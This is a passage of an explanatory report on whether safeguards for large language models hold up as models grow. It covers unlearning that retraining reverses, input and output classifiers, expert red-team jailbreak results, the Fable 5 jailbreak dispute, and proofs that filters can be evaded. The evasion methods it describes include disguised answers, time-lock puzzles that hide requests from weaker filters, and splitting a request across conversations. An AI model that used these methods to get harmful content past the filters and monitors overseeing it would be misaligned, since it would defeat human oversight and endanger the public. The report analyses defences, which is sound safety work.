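The bigger problem is that unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the model. The survey describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. It cites the researchers' conclusion that unlearning is not much more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge.

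*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports a similar failure with three unlearning methods, including a new one, on a model with 7 billion parameters. After 200 retraining steps of eight examples each, the model had regained nearly all of its performance on hazardous biology questions. The new method held up best when the retraining used only Wikipedia text, but not when it used documents related to the forgotten subject.

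Recovery from unrelated text is the strongest evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in a model's parameters. A model retrained on papers about viruses might be learning the material afresh, but if Wikipedia articles on other subjects bring the knowledge back, it must have been in the parameters already. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that a model never trained on the forgotten material should not recover it from harmless data, but unlearned models tend to do so. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes recent work in which questions about different fictional authors revived forgotten answers because the new questions had the same sentence structure as the old ones.

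One explanation involves how training changes the parameters. The survey describes how a common unlearning method leaves a model in a narrow valley, where its error is low but rises steeply in every direction. Even a small change to the parameters then moves it out of the valley and undoes the unlearning. Some researchers therefore look for parameters that still work after the worst small change:

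Best parameters = those with the lowest error after the most damaging small change

This favours a wide valley over a narrow one. Other methods simulate an attacker's retraining while the developer trains the model. They may make harmful material harder to recover, but O'Brien and colleagues found that people could consistently undo the methods available in 2025 within several hundred retraining steps.

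### Does size make unlearning harder?

The evidence on size is limited and mixed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Before unlearning, larger models were better at reproducing the target text, especially word for word. Scores for exact reproduction grew as model size to the power of 0.269, and scores for paraphrased questions grew as size to the power of 0.111. Ten times the parameters would raise exact-reproduction scores by about 86% and paraphrased-question scores by about 29%.

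After unlearning, the scores were similar at every size, and larger models kept more of their other abilities. On this evidence, unlearning works about as well on larger models, even though they have more harmful material to remove.

That result covers what a model outputs straight after unlearning. Rathi and Radford tested how well unlearning survives retraining and found that it was less durable in larger models. Among the safeguards they compared, RMU showed the fastest drop, as models grew, in the computing power needed to undo it relative to the original training. A large unlearned model may therefore look as safe as a small one yet need proportionally less computing power to restore. Neither study included a model close in size to today's largest, so the trend could change.

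### Once the parameters are public

Imperfect unlearning matters less when a company keeps the model's parameters on its own servers, because users can't retrain the model without the company's cooperation. If the company sells fine-tuning as a service, it can repeat the removal afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that adding the original unlearning change to a retrained model reduced its hazardous knowledge again, even after the model had been trained on the material it was supposed to forget.

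*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's article about the filtering project it helped run, argues that refusals and input filters are only plausibly effective when people use a model through an interface that the developer monitors. The developer of an open-weight model can't ensure this, because anyone with a downloaded copy can switch off the filters and retrain away the refusals, sometimes in a few steps. In the safety gap experiments, larger models had more hazardous knowledge left once their safeguards were removed.

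Size does little to protect such a model from retraining. Retraining a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes roughly ten times the computation. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* take about 34 hours to retrain on one graphics chip, so models ten times larger would take about 340 hours, which a small company could easily afford.

Filtering is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. It is the only method here that forces an attacker to find the dangerous text and train the model on it, instead of uncovering what the model has already learned. But the developer has to filter the data correctly before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

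## Can filters around a model contain what the model knows?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. It can check requests and answers with separate classifiers, look for suspicious accounts and reserve the riskiest abilities for people it has vetted. In the best-defended systems, these measures have greatly increased the time and effort needed to find jailbreaks, although skilled testers still find them. How well a filter works depends more on the filter than on the model's size, but a failure does more damage when the model is more capable.

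### Layers of protection

Companies now surround safety training with several other layers of protection. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the layers OpenAI uses for GPT-5.6. Some classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and pause the answer if it seems to be turning harmful. A fast classifier also checks whether each conversation involves biology or cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower model assesses whether the answer breaks the rules. OpenAI also acts against accounts that misuse the model and limits access to the most sensitive abilities to vetted defenders.

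If two layers failed independently, their failure rates would multiply:

P(harmful answer gets through) = P(refusal fails) × P(classifier misses it)

If the model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests and a classifier independently misses 2% of the harmful answers, 0.1% of harmful requests succeed. But attackers look for prompts that beat both layers, and a disguise that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the classifier. If the classifier misses 40% of the answers that result, 2% of harmful requests succeed, 20 times as many. A second layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. Account monitoring is useful for this reason, since someone who needs hundreds of attempts to find a jailbreak leaves a record of them, however well each prompt is disguised.

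### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's best-known filters. The researchers used a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permitted content, to generate many artificial training examples. They added harmless text to teach the classifiers what not to block. To cover a new danger, they can change the constitution and generate new examples. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it appears, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

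Anthropic reported that the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, according to Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026). The filters required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real users' requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added computation and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

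They also found it easier to break than they wanted. They asked testers to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 of these in the researchers' version of the 2025 system, including four that got answers to all eight questions. The testers estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

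One weakness was that the output classifier checked answers without the question. An answer in disguised terms could look harmless on its own but be plainly dangerous when read with the request.

Getting past the filters did make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The jailbreak tax was therefore about 56% and 34% of its normal accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could develop a third that reduces accuracy less.

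### Cheaper filters that see the whole conversation

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more compute than the 2025 design, so they looked for ways to reduce that. In a two-stage system, a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it doesn't block anything itself.

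In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. This is a simple formula that turns the guarded model's internal activity into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

P(harmful) = σ(w · activity + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute its internal activity anyway. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

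The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers, and combining it with one of them worked better than combining two of them. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Cost relative to 2025 design | Real requests refused |
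|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

Some of the improvements are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The fortyfold reduction in computation is relative to their computationally heavy exchange classifier; relative to the 2025 design, it is about 29-fold, which is still impressive. If that design added about 23% to the computation needed to run a model, the new one adds less than 1%.

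The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. The final version had one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. If the two were equally robust, the final version would do this well by chance about 15% of the time. The bounty testers found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic, and the tests covered only weapons of mass destruction.

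### What a stricter filter costs

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the threshold score for blocking. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
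|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 90%, blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests | 90 | 10 | About 500 |
| Strict: catches 99%, blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests | 99 | 1 | About 5,000 |

The strict threshold stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 4,500 more legitimate ones. About 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because harmful requests are so rare. The strict threshold is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is more than 500 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. That is probably true for a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, but probably not for a chatbot that might write an insult. A more capable model therefore justifies a stricter filter, even though its users will have more legitimate requests blocked.

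Cybersecurity makes the choice especially difficult because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic's explanation of its filters divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses, such as making ransomware; high-risk activities that professionals also carry out legitimately, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability; low-risk activities that mostly help defenders; and activities it aims to allow, such as debugging. Whether a security test is legitimate or criminal often depends on whether the system's owner agreed to it, which a classifier can't determine from the text. Anthropic therefore expects to block the high-risk category until it can better limit access to trusted users.

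Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards, gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. It contains more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, each paired with a similar harmless prompt.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested companies' safeguards by attacking them, with the companies' cooperation. Its main measure is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the institute broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

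That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, but the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small.

The improvement was also uneven. The Institute often found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects than on biological misuse, which is one of the most heavily defended. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models were among the quickest to jailbreak.

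The Institute expected that more capable models might resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, but did not find strong evidence of this. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute thinks robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

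The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 results suggest that those defences still don't hold against experts. In February, the Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers later developed one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

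OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The Institute still found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI said it had reproduced and dealt with the attacks reported to it, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

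Another test in July 2026 gives a more favourable picture of the same model. FAR.AI, the organisation behind the safety gap experiments, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subjects. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

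| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 are compatible, because FAR.AI used basic attacks built from known techniques while the Institute used experts who could invent new ones. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, and passing it does not mean a model is secure. The gap between companies may matter more than either result, because someone blocked by one company's filter can try another company's model. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the safety of the whole system depends heavily on the weakest advanced models that people can reach.

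Even imperfect filters can give defenders time to fix vulnerable software or prepare in other ways. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. But the cost of developing a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so the delay may be short.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, two of the most capable models went offline because of a disagreement about one jailbreak. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so size doesn't explain any difference in what they would do. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 was for general use.

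On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*).

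Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* summarises the government's concern that if people can jailbreak a leading model into helping with cyberattacks, that ability could reach someone who threatens national security. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on a report of such a jailbreak, because a suspension can be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only filters separated it from the public version. Three days after launch, nobody could be sure that a narrow bypass wouldn't lead to a broader one.

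Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the only evidence it had received was verbal. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and claimed that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a transparent legal process. It warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

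In tests Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models also found the vulnerabilities, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8. All eight models tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do with weaker models. Anthropic also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

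This account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic describes what the jailbreak produced as routine defensive work, within a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. But the jailbreak also produced exploit code, and Anthropic's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. The comparison with other models is therefore a better argument than the claim that the work was routine, and outsiders could check it by giving those models the same tasks.

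The two sides reached an agreement over the following weeks. On June 26, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working on standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The agreement did not settle whether the original order was justified, because Anthropic had changed its safeguards in the meantime.

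The main change was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier will work against the next. To get this result, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, as RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) also reports. A strict threshold is easier to justify when users still get an answer after a false alarm. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If it also answers the blocked requests, the new classifier may have done little to reduce the harm from this technique.

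### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the problem in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different tasks, targets or types of attack it works on.
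- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain gets a 0 overall, however easy it is to use.

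Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software vulnerability. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, on the draft's assumption that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks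 about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Under either scheme, the Fable 5 dispute would depend largely on the score for capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the gain was zero and the jailbreak needed no emergency response. If officials thought the technique could reach abilities that other models lacked, they would have had to give it a higher score and explain why. Scoring the gain is more useful than arguing about whether Fable 5 had been "jailbroken", because both sides could agree that it had and still disagree about the danger.

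However, the moving baseline means that weak safeguards at one company could make failures at every other company look less serious. If a poorly protected competitor will already help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-protected model adds nothing and scores 0. The harm people can do with AI could therefore rise steadily while the ratings stay low, as in the "boiling frog" scenario for open-weight releases.

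### One filter, many sizes

A developer can put the same external classifier around models of very different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues used classifiers based on the small Claude Haiku models to guard the larger Sonnet and Opus models. One of their comparisons used different guarded models, but they did not think this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

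A filter can add proportionally less compute to a larger model. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter if the model uses all its parameters for every token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything would add about 10% to the compute needed to run a 40-billion-parameter model, but about 1% for a 400-billion-parameter model. A linear probe takes even less compute, but developers have to train a new one for each model because it reads that model's internal activity.

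However, a small classifier may not understand everything a more capable model does. The UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker could converse with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitor can't read. Similarly, GPT-4 understood requests in an unusual format but didn't reliably refuse them. Developers may have to improve the filter as the model improves, even if the filter stays much smaller than the model.

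Companies generally decide when to add safeguards by testing what a model can do, not by counting its parameters. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how its members set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model that reaches one could otherwise enable serious harm. This makes sense because the harm from a filter's failure depends on what gets through. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 bypass exposed only abilities that a much weaker model already had. A similar bypass that exposed everything Mythos 5 can do would have been far more dangerous, even at the same failure rate. If a developer puts an existing filter around a model that can do ten times as much damage, the filter has to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected harm the same, and it may have to block many more legitimate requests to achieve that.

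## Is the problem built into scale?

Researchers have proved that language models and their filters can't be perfectly safe, but none of the main proofs shows that a model must become more dangerous as it grows. The proof most closely related to scale concerns the gap in computing power between a model and its filter. An opposing theory suggests that robustness may require more parameters.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

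People who call the problem fundamental may mean any of these claims:

- No model can be perfectly safe, whatever its size.
- Risk must rise with size, however careful the developer is.
- The cost of containment must rise with size, so a developer can keep risk steady only by spending more.

If perfect safety is impossible at every size, that alone is no reason to prefer a small model. If risk must rise with size, the only way to avoid the increase is to stop building larger models. If only the cost of safeguards rises, what matters is how fast. A safeguard that always uses a tenth of a model's computation gets more expensive as the model grows, but a developer who can afford the model can probably afford the safeguard.

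### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Safety training usually makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a long enough prompt can make such behaviour likely again. They treat a model as a mixture of two personas, one good and one bad:

P(text) = α × P(text from the bad persona) + (1 − α) × P(text from the good persona)

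Here α is the bad persona's share before anyone has typed anything. A prompt changes the shares. If it contains sentences that the bad persona would be much more likely to write, the model's next sentence will probably come from the bad persona too. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad persona by at least e^β on average, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two apart. The number of sentences that makes the personas about equally likely is therefore roughly:

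Sentences = ln(1/α) ÷ β

If β is 5, it takes a prompt of about 2.8 sentences to bring out a bad persona with a share of one in a million, and about 5.5 sentences for one with a share of one in a trillion. Making the persona a million times rarer therefore lengthens the required prompt by less than three sentences.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, using text from a copy they had trained to be disagreeable. Their estimates of ln(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which puts the bad persona's initial share between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Even so, about three sentences were enough to bring out the behaviour. A standard instruction to behave well delayed it by about one sentence.

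Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may even shorten the prompt an attacker needs. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for its base model, perhaps because training makes bad behaviour more distinct as well as rarer. If training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 2 to 10, the number of sentences needed would fall from about 3.5 to 2.1.

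The theorem assumes that the two personas stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and it guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence. It doesn't cover methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. The experiments tested attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which almost any model can imitate. A long prompt of this kind can't give a model technical knowledge it lacks. It also consists of text that displays the bad behaviour, which an input classifier might detect, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help.

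The formula doesn't include the number of parameters. Size might affect α or β, but the theorem doesn't predict whether it would raise or lower them, so it supports only the claim that no model is perfectly safe. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) combines the same kind of limit for training that leaves bad outputs possible with limits on the filters that developers add afterwards.

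### Filters that judge meaning

A filter can check exactly whether a text contains a listed word, but judging what the text means is harder. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) connect this problem to Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. Language models can write programs, so no filter can identify all the malicious ones without error. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point out that detecting malware is still difficult in practice.

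Another of their proofs covers answers of limited length. If a model can disguise its answer in a way that the user knows how to reverse, a filter that checks only the disguised text can't determine its meaning. Any innocent-looking text might be a harmful answer in disguise, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything. The proof assumes that the model can disguise its answer accurately and that the filter has no access to the user's instructions. The strict result therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's exchange classifier, which checks the request and the answer together.

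Harmless answers can also be combined into a harmful one. A malicious program may consist of parts that each have innocent uses, and a user could ask for them in separate conversations. In the extreme case, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time through a filter that permits only two different answers. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 24,000 requests, which a company monitoring its accounts would probably notice. In realistic cases the user also has to know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may need less help from a model.

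These arguments refer to a model's ability but not its size. The proof about disguises doesn't apply to a model that can't reliably disguise its answers, much as some small models were too weak to follow complicated jailbreaks. But Glukhov and colleagues note that a tool for running code can supply the missing ability, so a developer could lose this protection without making the model larger.

Newer papers extend this reasoning. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a guardrail that checks each program before an AI agent runs it cannot block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. It also proves that any finite blacklist will miss some dangerous programs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if no algorithm can decide whether outputs comply with a policy, a guard that never lets a violation through must also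 block infinitely many permitted outputs.

This may be less serious than it sounds. Infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a million, but they make up only a millionth of all whole numbers. The paper notes that the theorem counts outputs and doesn't show that any of the blocked ones are valuable.

### A filter weaker than its model

Companies often guard a large model with a much smaller classifier. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that such a filter can fail even if its designers do everything right. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but which take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One type involves squaring a number r again and again, t times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

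Answer = r^(2^t) mod n

Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of n has to do the squarings in order. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications.

The proof uses a puzzle to hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks just like an innocent one. A model that runs for long enough can solve the puzzle and act on the request, but a much faster filter can't solve it, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

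This result bears on scale more directly than the others because it depends on the gap in computation between the model and its filter. If a developer enlarges the model and keeps the same filter, that gap may widen. To prevent this, the filter's computation would have to grow with the model's, though it could remain a constant share of the total. A small classifier takes up a smaller share of the computation when the model is larger, but the theorem suggests that it may also be less secure.

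However, the gap is in computation, which depends on more than a model's size. A 4-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning performs about 800 trillion operations, twice as many as a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens. Solving a time-lock puzzle also requires sequential steps, while many of a model's parameters work in parallel. Longer reasoning could therefore widen the relevant gap more than extra parameters would.

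The theorem also shows only that a vulnerable model exists, not that every model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, because it is designed to solve hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take the weakness seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a deployed model is to have it.

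If a model cooperates with an attacker and the two share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can provably fail. An attacker might create this situation by planting a backdoor through data poisoning. But teaching a model to decrypt messages would probably be much harder than teaching it to write gibberish after a trigger, which is what 250 poisoned documents achieved.

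The researchers also prove that a filter on the model's answers can fail, even if the filter is more powerful than the model, when neither can directly check whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers. They accept that a working filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as with a slur.

These results all concern filters that don't have access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's linear probe reads that activity, so the proofs don't rule it out, but they don't show that it will work either. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgement. They argue that if a filter has to be as capable as the model, developers have to make the filter trustworthy, and then might as well use it in place of the model. That objection is weaker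 for a classifier, which outputs only a label and so can't give anyone dangerous instructions.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that systems with filters can never be completely safe. This could be true even if almost nobody could find the holes.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can give false answers even when no one attacks it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some base models must make up facts even if their training data contains no errors. The proof applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated.

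The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that a model can't work out from anything else:

Hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The share of facts that appear only once in a sample indicates how many others are missing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in new text will be ones the sample didn't include. A calibrated model assigns about the right total probability to these unseen birthdays, but it has no information about which dates are correct. Since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, nearly all of that probability goes to false claims. The model should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of the birthdays it states.

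The result holds for any type of model, and the formula doesn't include the number of parameters. A larger model can't learn a birthday that isn't in its data. More data may not help either, because in many kinds of collection the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation but might make this problem worse, because a fact on ten copies of one page would then appear only once.

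Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem gives no reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent references to publications that its training data mentions many times. The theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) allows a model to answer "I don't know". A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and declined everything else would never hallucinate. It would also be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

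Developers can train models to decline, but common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and deducting points for errors:

Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here p is the chance that the answer is right and t is the required confidence. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. When an answer has an 80% chance of being right, giving it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should decline and score zero.

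A small model may find it easier than a large one to recognize the limits of its knowledge. OpenAI's article about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. According to the article, being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

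The theory leaves out falsehoods that appear in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines truth only by the source of that text. If a model learns from Wikipedia, a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. Popular misconceptions in the training text would count as facts, so the theorem can't explain why larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more of these misconceptions.

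### Why robustness might need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason to expect larger models to be safer in one respect. A model with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit those examples. But it may be very sensitive, so that a tiny change to an input causes a large change in the output. Attackers exploit this sensitivity when they alter an image slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The theorem sets a minimum for it:

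Sensitivity ≥ roughly √(n × d ÷ p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of dimensions needed to describe each one and p is the number of parameters. The table shows the minimum for a million examples with 100 dimensions each, leaving out constants.

| Parameters | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 |
| 4 million | 5 |
| 25 million | 2 |
| 100 million | 1 |

Fitting the data takes about a million parameters, while fitting it smoothly takes about 100 million. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit, because training might still produce a sensitive one.

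The researchers compared the theorem with earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They used the theorem to predict that a robust model would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy became high somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they predicted at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust models of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the true number of dimensions in a photograph.

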